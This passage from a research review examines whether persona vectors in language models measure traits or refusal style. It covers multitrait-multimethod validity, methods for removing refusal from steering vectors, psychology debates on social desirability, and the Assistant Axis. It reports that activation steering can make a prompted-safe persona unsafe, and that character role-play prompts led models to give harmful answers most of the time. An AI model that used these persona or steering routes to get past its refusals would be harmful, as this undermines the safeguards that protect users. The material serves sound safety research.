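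An activation analysis, also from an earlier version of the study, found a shared change. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one per trait, and measured how each copy's average activations on 50 neutral prompts had shifted from the original model's. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, even when the two traits were behavioural opposites. Each shift had a component along one common direction, about 52% of the shift's length. That component alone would give two otherwise unrelated shifts a cosine of 0.52², or about 0.27.

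Removing the common direction did not make expected opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, any more opposed than random pairs of traits. Hunter and colleagues had found six groups of traits in behaviour, but only the group centred on empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. The common direction can't be a loss of safety training, since a base model has had none. It may instead reflect the style of the training responses.

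Persona vectors should be less affected by this kind of drift, because both sets of responses come from the same model and any change they share cancels out. The fine-tuning directions come from comparing a changed model with the original, so they include the whole change.

### How close is this to a multitrait-multimethod study?

Hunter and colleagues used many traits and several techniques, and two of their results allow a rough test of Campbell and Fiske's third criterion, which requires a trait to agree with itself across methods more than it agrees with other traits within a method. The correlation was 0.58 both for the same trait across techniques and for different traits within a technique, so the criterion is not met on this comparison. However, the comparison favours drift, because an average over many runs is less noisy than a single run with a system prompt.

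Unlike a true multitrait-multimethod study, the design correlates patterns of change instead of trait scores. Suppose a system prompt for narcissism and fine-tuning for narcissism each raise the power-seeking score by one unit and lower the agreeableness score by one unit. The two patterns agree perfectly, but this doesn't show that the narcissism score measures narcissism.

Unlike a correlation, spillover between two traits can differ by direction. After fine-tuning, the effect of trait A on trait B correlated only weakly (0.18) with the effect of B on A. After reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.56.

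GPT-5.6-luna scored every response for all four techniques, so any halo effect in its ratings would appear under each technique and make the patterns look more alike. Claude Haiku 5.5 rescored 1,200 responses, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with GPT-5.6-luna's, but the two models may well share a bias. Hunter and colleagues only spot-checked the scores against human judgement.

The same limitation applies to their factor analysis. They treated 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as respondents and found three groups of traits, which were nearly the same in all three models. One group combined sycophancy with narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. These traits may be related in the models, or the judge may give similar ratings to any response that sounds grandiose.

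Each combination of trait, technique and model was also run only once, so we can't tell how much of the difference between two techniques is due to chance. Noise would lower all the correlations, especially where a technique barely changed the model's behavior, as with examples in the prompt for the tuned Qwen model.

### Safety rankings under prompting and steering

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with activation steering, which was not one of the four techniques. They gave four models 25 personas built from Big Five traits and ranked the personas by how often each led to unsafe responses. With system prompts, the rankings were similar in all four models (correlations from 0.71 to 0.96), so a developer might reasonably assume that some personas are safer than others.

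The personas' safety ranking under prompting did not hold under steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the persona with high conscientiousness and high agreeableness was among the safest when a prompt described it, but the least safe when the researchers added the matching vectors. The same reversal occurred in a model from the DeepSeek family, but not clearly in QwQ-32B. In Gemma-3-27B and the larger of two Qwen models, the personas differed too little under steering for their order to be informative.

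The difference might arise simply because steering produces a more extreme version of the persona, so Li and colleagues matched the two techniques on how strongly the persona showed in harmless conversations. The conscientious and agreeable persona was still safe with a prompt and unsafe with steering, while a persona with low conscientiousness did not reverse. At the weakest steering strength, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.90. This correlation is based on only five personas (reported p = 0.037), so its size is uncertain.

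The reversal in Llama probably occurred because the conscientiousness vector pointed away from the refusal direction more than any other trait vector did. Steering towards conscientiousness would then also reduce refusal, whereas a prompt describing a careful, rule-following person would not. Li and colleagues treat this as a partial explanation for one model, because it did not fully predict the results for combined traits in other models. Still, the reversal shows why a contaminated vector matters in practice, since a safety test of the prompted persona would not have detected the problem in the steered one.

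### Vectors from before safety training

One way to keep safety-trained refusals out of a vector is to extract it before the model learns them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they wrote descriptions of a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

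Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour developed much more slowly than evil. Vectors from early in pretraining also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. The evil and sycophancy vectors had weaker effects after preference training, which teaches a model to favour some responses over others. In a second model, Apertus-8B, most of the evil vectors from pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

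These results show that a persona vector can work without containing anything learned in safety training. The early vectors may still contain some caution, because pretraining text includes plenty of refusals and moral advice, and the description of the good Alex mentions "a strong ethical compass". Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how strongly the trait showed and whether the text was coherent, but not whether steering changed refusal. Comparing early and late vectors with the chat model's refusal direction would show how much refusal later training adds to them.

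Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether the form of the text matters by building vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were all below 0.5, but each vector raised the evil score in all three kinds of text. The kind of text used for testing affected the gains more than the kind used to build the vector. Gains were 19 to 26 points in dialogues but only 4 to 7 in stories.

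The evil vector from descriptions also produced more retaliation for wounded pride, while the one from dialogues produced more harm in the name of a moral cause. But replacing the judge model hardly changed the vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93 for all four traits. Feng and colleagues similarly found that a much smaller model could write the pipeline's prompts and still produce vectors that steered well. Swapping the judge or the prompt writer is therefore a weak test of whether a vector depends on the method, because most of the method stays the same.

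A cosine just below 0.5 is hard to interpret without comparing different traits. If the vectors for evil and impoliteness had a cosine of 0.6 when both came from descriptions, the form of the text would affect the vectors more than the trait does. These two vectors changed in parallel during pretraining, so this is worth checking.

### Is there a full study of persona vectors?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published multitrait-multimethod study that includes persona vectors as one of its methods.

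In the closest study, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had models play 75 fictional characters and public figures, and 200 users whose personas came from chat logs. Each persona answered a questionnaire, chose between options in 30 scenarios and wrote replies to 18 prompts for a judge model to score. All three methods measured the same six narrow personality traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and emotional volatility.

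Questionnaire scores had average correlations of 0.69 to 0.80 with the scenario choices and 0.59 to 0.71 with the written replies, depending on the dataset. These are far higher than the correlations Contreras found between self-reports and human ratings, but Contreras compared different models, while Zhang and colleagues compared personas, whose prompts can raise all three scores together.

The evidence for discriminant validity was weaker. Scores for the same trait from different methods agreed more closely than scores for different traits in 63% to 75% of comparisons, where chance would give about 50%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a response style that moved all six traits together could not produce this result. But a style that raises some traits and lowers others could. For example, a tendency to give flattering answers would raise respectfulness and lower volatility in every method.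 Zhang and colleagues accept that their checks can't separate the persona from the model's own style, and they did not measure the model's activations.

Karny and colleagues compared activation readings with the level of a trait written into the system prompt. The prompted level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the readings for traits such as empathy and formality, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. They note that frequent refusals may have left too few examples to build good vectors for some traits. These results are evidence of convergent validity, but each trait was tested separately, so they don't show whether prompting for empathy would also have raised the sycophancy reading.

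*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it compares two text-analysis tools that build psychological profiles of users. The tools' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The paper also reports low correlations between different traits as evidence that neither tool confuses one trait with another. But those correlations were between one tool's scores and the other's, so they can't show whether a single tool gives similar scores to different traits.

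A suitable method for measuring traits from activations may already exist. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses persona vectors to score a model from 0 to 100 on each of the Big Five traits. The method also uses a judge model's ratings, so a full study would need a questionnaire or human raters as a more independent comparison. The study would also have to measure refusal as a separate trait to show whether it affects the Big Five scores.

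## Can response style be removed from a steering direction?

Researchers who suspect that a persona vector also captures refusal or hedging can either rebuild it from better contrastive pairs or correct the existing vector. Collecting better pairs takes more work but requires fewer assumptions about how the model represents refusal.

### Crossing the trait with the style

The standard pipeline controls whether the model is told to be callous or kind, but not whether it refuses. A crossed design controls both, which gives four groups of responses. The examples below are invented replies to a user who has lost a job and wants advice.

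| | Answers | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Callous | CA: "Update your CV and stop moping." | CR: "Not my problem. Ask someone else." |
| Kind | KA: "I'm so sorry. Shall we look at some openings?" | KR: "I'm so sorry, but I can't advise you on this." |

Let CA, CR, KA and KR also stand for the average activations of the four groups. Then

trait effect = ½[(CA − KA) + (CR − KR)]

style effect = ½[(CR − CA) + (KR − KA)]

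interaction = (CR − KR) − (CA − KA)

Each difference in the trait effect compares two groups with the same style. In the first example of a contaminated vector, partial refusals were more common on the callous side, which added 0.28r to the vector. The crossed design removes the 0.28r term because it gives every group equal weight, however many responses the group contains.

The interaction measures whether the trait looks different in refusals than in answers. If the model's refusals are equally polite under both instructions, CR − KR is zero and the trait effect is half of CA − KA. That effect still points in the right direction, but the interaction is as long as CA − KA, a sign that the refusals contain no callousness. The researcher can then use CA − KA alone.

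The callous and kind refusals also have to be alike. If the callous refusals are on moral grounds and the kind ones are for lack of expertise, CR − KR will include the difference between those reasons.

In the worst case, every callous response is a refusal and every kind response is an answer. The ordinary vector is then CR − KA, which equals the trait effect plus the style effect. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applies the same decomposition to directions that seem to track whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually believe their correct answers, so these directions might track belief instead.

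Lu asked four models questions about mathematics and films, sampling eight answers to each question. Lu kept the questions that had both a correct and a wrong answer, then asked each model whether it believed its answers. The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

In all eight tests that built a direction from correctness labels alone on one subject and applied it to the other, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. After varying correctness and belief independently, Lu measured how often each direction ranked a pair of these responses in the order its name implied (guessing would score 0.5). The belief direction scored 0.57 to 0.93 and the correctness direction 0.17 to 0.44, so the original direction had mostly tracked belief.

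The correctness direction also did worse than guessing on new questions from the same subject in seven of eight tests. Crossing can produce this result because it separates the two averages without making the directions perpendicular. Suppose the trait effect has length 1, the style effect has length 3, and the cosine between them is 0.5. Going from a kind refusal to a callous answer adds the trait effect and subtracts the style effect. The reading along the trait direction changes by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the kind refusal scores as more callous than the callous answer.

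A crossed vector may therefore estimate the trait well and still give misleading readings when the style effect is large. Lu tested readings but not steering, and did not study character traits.

### When a group is empty

The calculation needs all four groups. gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil examples, so Zeng and colleagues had no evil answers, the equivalent of CA. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) gives the same three formulas for comparing changes to a model's activations and notes that none of the effects can be calculated from a dataset without valid groups.

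One could estimate the missing average, CA, by assuming no interaction, so that CA = CR + KA − KR. The estimated trait effect is then CR − KR, the difference between callous and kind refusals. But that difference might be mostly curtness. Let t be the true difference between callous and kind answers, and let c be a perpendicular direction of equal length for curtness. If CR − KR is 0.2t + 0.6c, its cosine similarity with t is only 0.32. One can't detect this error from the data, because measuring the interaction requires the missing group.

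Nearly empty groups cause a similar problem. Two of Lu's test sets contained only 13 and 4 correct answers that the model rejected, and the results for both were inconclusive. A researcher who can't fill a group should report that the pairs don't separate the trait from refusal.

### Harmless questions and near misses

A model is less likely to refuse if the questions give it no reason to. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested emotions with 55 everyday writing tasks, such as a short story about someone buying groceries. Similar tasks would suit traits such as openness or assertiveness, but they would work less well for callousness because the vector would come only from mild examples.

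Harmless questions don't prevent refusals when the instruction itself causes them. The word "evil" in the instruction caused refusals in gpt-oss-20b, even though one of the questions for that trait was about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Harmless questions also do little to reduce hedging, because a model can recommend a film firmly or with many caveats.

Near-miss contrasts pair replies that are as similar as possible apart from the trait. For callousness, the caring reply might be "You'll find another job. I'll read your CV tonight", and the callous one "You'll find another job. I'm tired of hearing about it". Both are short and free of caveats, and they differ mainly in concern for the person.

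In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) automated this approach for word meanings. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they asked it to guess a word from each of two lists of clues. Both lists contained "money" and "finance", but one added "teller" and "account", and the other added "bonds" and "reserve". They removed pairs of prompts that revealed the answer, differed in length by more than two tokens, or failed a check by another language model. They also removed near-duplicates and pairs whose two prompts could not be distinguished using the steered model's activations. About 130 of 500 pairs remained. At that rate, 100 usable pairs would require nearly 400 candidates.

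A judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's shift towards the target word on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.28 on sentences that suited the target word, 0.66 on sentences that suited the original word, and 0.18 on unrelated ones. The vectors also disturbed unrelated text much less than vectors computed from the model's word embeddings did. That comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the shared clues contributed. Wang and colleagues applied the format to sycophancy only in a smaller set of experiments.

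Matching can also remove part of the trait. If bluntness is part of callousness, pairs whose two responses are equally blunt will leave bluntness out of the vector.

### Subtracting a refusal direction

The simplest correction afterwards is projection. The researcher computes a refusal direction from separate data, scales it to length 1, and subtracts the part of the persona vector that lies along it:

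v′ = v − (v · r)r

Here v · r is the length of v along r. Projecting r out of the earlier vector 0.6t + 0.4r leaves 0.6t, which points exactly along the trait because the trait and refusal directions are perpendicular in that example.

Removing a response style from a steering direction may also remove part of the trait. Suppose the true trait direction is 0.8u − 0.6r, where r is the refusal direction and u is perpendicular to it, both with length 1. Someone with this trait would also refuse less. Projecting out r leaves 0.8u, whose cosine similarity with the true trait direction is 0.8.

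The correction can therefore do more harm than the contamination. If refusals in the data added 0.3r, the measured vector would be 0.8u − 0.3r, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the trait, and projection would reduce that to 0.8. If refusals added 0.9r, the measured vector would be 0.8u + 0.3r, with a cosine similarity of 0.54, and projection would raise it to 0.8. In this example, projection helps only when refusals add more than 0.6r, and a researcher can't tell from the measured vector alone how much they added.

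Projection can also remove too little. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* distinguishes safety refusals from general refusals. The directions for safety refusals come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and those for general refusals come from comparing refusals of harmless questions with answers to the same questions. One direction was enough to control safety refusals in both models tested.

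Even five directions could not fully capture general refusals, and the directions for safety refusals had little effect on them. In the smaller model, removing three or more directions also began to make the text incoherent. The study doesn't establish whether using more directions would be enough.

A refusal to be callous about a lost job has features of both kinds, because the question is harmless but the model objects to the instruction. Subtracting one safety-refusal direction could leave much of this refusal in the steering vector. Researchers have found that persona and refusal directions can interact even when they are nearly perpendicular, so a low cosine similarity does not prove that they are separate.

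### Subtracting what traits share

A researcher can look for what the vectors of many traits have in common instead of choosing a refusal direction in advance. If refusals contaminate all the vectors, the common part should contain refusal. The simplest version of this method averages the vectors and projects the average out of each one.

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, use a more targeted version. They compute activation differences for several behaviours, pool them, and find the main directions in which the differences vary. For each example, they also measure how strongly the model leans towards refusing:

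margin = log P(refuse) − log P(comply)

They removed the two directions most closely correlated with this margin, then compared what remained of each behaviour. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sycophancy and on categories of refusal such as copyright and deception.

Before response style was removed, the directions for the refusal categories looked very similar. Afterwards, their overlap ranged from low to high. Much of the similarity had come from the shared decision to refuse or comply. But removing one behaviour from the activations still often changed another about as much as the one removed, and some pairs with little overlap affected each other strongly.

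Those interventions used the directions from before the removal, so they don't show whether the corrected ones would steer more cleanly. Sharma and colleagues also subtract the average difference before looking for directions. A persona vector is itself an average difference, so their method would need changes before it could correct one.

There is more direct evidence on the Big Five. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, built trait directions from 5,000 high and 5,000 low examples per trait. The directions were clearly correlated:

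| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | | | |
| Extraversion | 0.25 | 0.04 | | |
| Neuroticism | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.46 | |
| Openness | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.68 | −0.48 |

If we reverse neuroticism so that every trait direction points toward its desirable end, all ten cosines are positive and average 0.39. Either a shared tendency to sound good or real relationships between the traits would produce this pattern.

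Bhandari and colleagues also report that three components explain more than 90% of the variance among the five directions. This is weaker evidence of shared structure than it sounds, because the usual method centres the five vectors first. Centring leaves at most four components, so the top three must explain at least 75% of the variance.

When Bhandari and colleagues made all five directions perpendicular, steering became substantially less effective. They therefore made only those pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 perpendicular. They suggest that some traits rely on shared meaning, and that removing it pushes the activations outside the range the model normally uses. Feng and colleagues similarly attribute the overlap between their "nervous" and "careless" vectors to text in which anxiety and inattention occur together.

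Other studies differ on how much the traits overlap and whether separating them does damage. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found nearly perpendicular directions for the Big Five, so the overlap may depend on the model or on the data used to build the vectors. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the trait vectors one after another, adjusting each for the effects of the earlier ones. The resulting vectors are close to perpendicular and can still control several traits at once. Training separate directions may therefore do less damage than subtracting the overlap afterwards.

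Trait vectors can still contain refusal after they are made perpendicular to each other. Suppose two unrelated traits have the vectors t₁ + 0.5r and t₂ + 0.5r, where t₁ and t₂ are the trait directions, r is the refusal direction, and all three are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.2, so subtracting 0.2 times the first from the second makes them perpendicular. The result is t₂ − 0.2t₁ + 0.4r. This lowers the refusal component only from 0.5 to 0.4 and adds some of the opposite of the first trait.

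### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues developed a method that tries to find unwanted directions without labels for them. It needs examples of the target trait and of several other traits or concepts, and has four steps:

1. Average the activations for each concept, then average those averages to get a common centre.
2. Subtract the centre from the target's average to get an initial steering vector, δ.
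3. For each concept c, compute a matrix S_c that records how far its examples lie from the centre in every direction. Then calculate A = S_target − w × (average S_c of the other concepts), where w is a chosen weight.
4. Find the k directions in which A is largest, and keep only the part of δ that lies within them.

The result keeps directions in which the target's examples vary more than the others do. To test this, Xenos and colleagues planted a false signal in the data for ten concepts by taking about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. Step 4 reduced the steering vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.85 to 0.07, and the drop in steering score from 46% to 12%. Projecting out the known topic direction worked slightly better, but required topic labels.

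They also tested the method on the Big Five personality traits. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and include only settings that kept the text fluent and relevant. Linear-AcT is a competing method that changes activations at several layers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 75.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Linear-AcT | 82.9 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, fixed settings | 80.1 | 84.2 | 76.5 |
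| Contrastive covariance, tuned for each trait | 83.1 | 86.3 | 82.4 |

The method was best on all three models when tuned, although its lead on Llama was only 0.2 points. With fixed settings, it did slightly worse than the difference of means on Gemma. These scores measure how well the vectors express a trait, and Xenos and colleagues did not test whether the vectors contained less refusal.

The method may not remove refusal from a trait's steering direction. It treats a direction as unwanted when the other concepts vary along it, as they often do with topic, but refusals may be concentrated in the target trait. Suppose 40% of the callous responses are refusals, compared with 2% for each of four other traits. The callous responses then vary about 13 times as much along the refusal direction as the others do, so with a weight of 1 the method would probably keep refusal as part of callousness.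 Using a larger weight or adding a set of ordinary refusals as another concept might remove it.

### Splitting a vector with a sparse autoencoder

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a steering vector into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each input from a few reusable directions. They match each token's activation from the positive examples with the most similar activation from the negative ones, and subtract the second from the first. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 16 directions, using about four for each.

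To find out what a direction represents, researchers steer the model with it and have a language model compare the output with unsteered text. Other judge models then discard directions that are unclear, irrelevant or redundant. The researchers can project any unwanted direction out of the original vector.

The tests covered medical text and unsafe responses, with two models and two layers each. For each vector, a judge named the main concept that the vector added to each of 128 replies, and consistency was measured by how similar those concepts were. The separated directions were more consistent on average than the original vector in seven of eight settings. In Llama on medical text, for example, the similarity rose from 0.18 to 0.46. Filtering explains part of the gain, because randomly chosen differences also became more consistent after the same filtering.

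The vector for unsafe responses included directions for rejecting a request, so a vector can contain a response style that counteracts the behavior it is labeled with.

Hiramatsu and colleagues did not test character traits. They trained on about 6,500 responses per side. A persona vector typically comes from about 100, which may be too few to learn reliable directions. The labels also depend on a judge. If a direction makes replies both colder and more likely to refuse, someone still has to decide whether to remove it.

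### Checks for a corrected vector

A corrected vector should have a larger effect than a random vector of equal length. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used this control with a vector for a model's preferences between tasks. Adding the vector to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the share of choices for the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Lu also compared each direction with one computed after shuffling the labels, to test whether the labels matter or any split of the same data would work as well.

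Projecting out a random direction is a weak control for projecting refusal out of a trait vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given vector, so removing it changes almost nothing, while removing refusal might take away half of the trait vector's length. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the part removed with refusal. Researchers should also compare the original and corrected vectors at steering strengths that raise the trait equally. Otherwise, the corrected vector may have fewer side effects only because it is weaker.

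The vector should also work in formats that were not used to build it. Researchers could test a vector built from conversations with instructions on multiple-choice questions, stories and conversations without instructions. Gilg and colleagues presented every pair of tasks in both orders, and Lu replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels X and Y, using each label for "yes" in some cases and "no" in others. Researchers should report the results for each format separately, because an average can hide that the vector pushes the model towards "yes".

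Finally, researchers should measure refusal alongside the trait. Gilg and colleagues measured the model's choices using only responses in which it chose a task, and counted refusals separately. Refusals stayed near their usual level in that experiment, but the same vector changed refusal on other kinds of prompts. A test of a corrected persona vector therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests, with separate counts of full refusals, partial refusals and caveats.

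## When is refusal or caution part of the trait itself?

If a model declines to mock a grieving user, the refusal may be evidence that the model isn't callous. Most of the corrections described so far treat refusal as something to remove from a trait score, which would overcorrect if the refusal reflects the trait. Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether people who describe themselves in glowing terms are flattering themselves or really are calmer and kinder than average.

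### Substance or style in people

In the early 1980s, many psychologists took a correlation with a social desirability scale as a sign that a personality questionnaire was invalid. McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, tested this on 215 adults whose spouses also rated them. If the scales measured only a response style, correcting the self-reports for it should have brought them closer to the spouses' ratings. In most cases, the correction reduced agreement. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scales mainly record real character, especially low neuroticism, and questioned the practice of correcting for them. The review *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales* also concludes that impression management scales are unsatisfactory measures of response style.

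The figures for neuroticism show how the argument works. Let x be the self-report, y the spouse's rating and s the person's desirability score. After removing s from x, the correlation with y is

r(corrected) = (r_xy − r_xs × r_ys) / √(1 − r_xs²)

In the 1983 study, r_xy was 0.58, r_xs was −0.49 and the corrected correlation was 0.49. If desirability scores had been unrelated to the spouses' ratings, the correction would have raised agreement to 0.67. Solving the formula for r_ys gives about −0.31, so spouses also tended to rate people with high desirability scores as less neurotic, as one would expect if those people really were less neurotic.

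Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, object that spouses are not neutral judges. They repeated the study with 70 couples and gave the desirability scale to both partners. Spouses with higher scores rated their partners as less neurotic (correlation −0.27), more agreeable (0.24) and more conscientious (0.33). The researchers attribute these correlations to bias, because a spouse's score describes the spouse, not the partner. If both partners tend to give flattering answers, that tendency accounts for part of the agreement between their ratings, and the correction could lower agreement even if the scale measured only style.

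A rough calculation suggests that shared bias isn't the whole explanation. If a person's desirability score were related to the spouse's rating only through the spouse's own bias, the correlation between the two could be no stronger than −0.27, even if partners had identical biases. The 1983 figures imply −0.31. The comparison is loose, because with so few couples the 95% confidence interval around −0.27 runs from about −0.48 to −0.03. Partners may also resemble each other in real character, in which case the correlations in the 2019 study would not reflect bias alone either.

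Studies with several raters give stronger evidence of bias. *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings* (Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, 2009) reports four multitrait-multimethod analyses in which the halo factor was mostly unique to each rater. In self-ratings, it correlated highly with a separate measure of evaluative bias. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) reworded Big Five items to make the desirable answer less obvious. Unlike the standard scales, the reworded ones gave little support for general factors above the five traits.

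Stability over time doesn't settle the dispute. Perinelli (2026) found that people largely kept their rank order on desirability scores and interpreted this as evidence of a trait. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* reports a similar result for army officer trainees, although they generally gave more flattering answers as applicants than three years later. But the halo factor in Anusic's study was also stable over short intervals. A tendency to overrate oneself can be lasting and still make a person's conscientiousness score too high.

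Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, compared desirability scores with behaviour instead of ratings. They combined 41 samples, totalling 8,980 people, who had played economic games, such as one in which a player receives money and decides how much to give to someone else. They reasoned that high scorers should be more generous if the scales measure virtue, and less generous if they measure exaggeration. The correlation between scores and generosity was 0.04 overall, 0.07 in hypothetical games and 0.02 in games with real stakes. They conclude that the scales clearly measure neither virtue nor exaggeration.

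This result may fit the style interpretation better than Lanz and colleagues allow. People who exaggerate their generosity need not be less generous than average, so a pure measure of exaggeration could have zero correlation with giving. But broad traits rarely predict specific behaviour well, so a weak correlation doesn't rule out some real virtue. Lanz and colleagues also cite a 2016 meta-analysis of self-reports and informant reports, which found a mixture of trait and style, with more trait than style.

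Much of the disagreement is about whether other people's ratings are an independent standard, and whether an inflated self-image is part of a person's character or only an artifact of the measurement. McCrae and Costa's results may not apply to job applicants, because their volunteers answered anonymously and had little to gain from making a good impression.

### Two views of a refusing model

The same disagreement arises for language models. On one view, safety training adds a response style on top of the model's existing dispositions. A model that declines to write an insult has learned what to say to such requests, and may be as hostile as before in other situations. On the other view, a model trained to refuse cruelty is to that extent less cruel, because a disposition is a pattern of behaviour, however the model acquired it. Trait definitions often rely on the second view. In the 53-trait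 audit, for example, the description of a model low in "evil" included declining harmful requests.

Correlations within one method can't decide between these views. Suppose a judge model rates many models' conversations for cruelty and recklessness, and the scores are

cruelty = −g + u₁

recklessness = −g + u₂

where g, u₁ and u₂ are unrelated and have equal variance. The two scores correlate 0.5. On the first view, g is a habit of refusing, which lowers both scores. On the second, g is a general concern for others. The correlation is the same in both cases.

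The views do make different predictions about other situations:

| Test | If refusal is only a manner | If refusal expresses the trait |
|---|---|---|
| The model must choose between actions and can't decline | Cruel choices are as common as in models that refuse less | Cruel choices are rarer |
| The same situation appears in another language or format | Caution weakens where refusal training was thin | Choices stay much the same |
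| Researchers compare the model before and after safety training | Only refusals and caveats change | Choices also change where there is nothing to refuse |

The available evidence covers each test only partly. In the multiple-choice scenarios of Popa and colleagues, some models almost never chose the psychopathic answer. This fits the second view, but the models could also have recognised the test and picked the approved answer. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on many different traits tended to make it less likely to refuse and less caring towards users. This also fits the second view, although the same judge model scored both changes.

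In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had models answer workplace questionnaires in Lithuanian and English. Answers differed between the two languages by an average of 0.26 points on the rating scale and correlated at 0.89 across items. But a model has no reason to refuse a question about attitudes to work, so this stability is weak evidence about caution.

The clearest evidence for the first view comes from changing the prompt. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to show both ends of several hundred trait scales. On 54 of the scales, one end was morally worse. When the prompt named only the trait, the model produced too few usable examples of the worse end on 18 of those 54. When the prompt also named a fictional character, such as the scheming Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*,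 the model produced enough examples on every scale.

Refusal therefore depended heavily on how Geng and colleagues worded the instruction. The result shows that refusal can hide a model's ability to portray a trait. It leaves open whether the model has the trait, since writing Baelish's lines does not show how a model would treat a user in distress.

### The Assistant Axis

A larger study looked for a general direction behind models' default character. Lu and colleagues instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and the same 240 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. A judge model removed responses that did not take on the role, including refusals. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations for each role and calculated

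Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average for fully played roles

Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie towards the Assistant end of the axis, while bard, ghost and leviathan lie towards the other end. In Qwen, among 240 traits, "transparent" and "grounded" are near the Assistant end, and "subversive" and "dramatic" are near the other. The axis is close to the direction along which the roles vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

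The axis may include some response style because of how Lu and colleagues built it. They counted a response as fully playing its role only if it did not mention being an AI, but default responses could mention this freely. Disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings" could therefore be part of the difference between the two sets of responses.

Even so, the axis does more than control refusal. Lu and colleagues gave the models harmful questions along with instructions to play a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. Most often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Llama, playing an "eco-extremist" asked how to disrupt businesses, suggested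 vandalism without steering and boycotts with it.

Lu and colleagues also tried an intervention that acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant end:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. A reading below τ rises to τ, and others stay the same. In Qwen and Llama, this adjustment cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But none of these tests was designed to detect needless refusals.

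The axis also predicts later behaviour. Lu and colleagues had a model play a role while answering a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first response was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful (absolute correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But distance from the Assistant is not the same as malice, since the "demon" role gave more harmful answers than the "angel" role even though both were about equally far from it.

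Part of the axis seems to predate safety training. When Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models and added it to base models, the base models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants, and more often described themselves as friendly or helpful. This suggests that post-training drew on existing ideas of helpful people, although it doesn't show that the base models would have declined harmful requests.

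On balance, these results point to a general disposition to stay in the Assistant's role, rather than just a habit of refusing. Staying in that role usually but not always goes with being harmless. However, the disposition is less stable than a trait should be. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems, where a lapse in caution could do serious harm.

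### Overlap between trait directions

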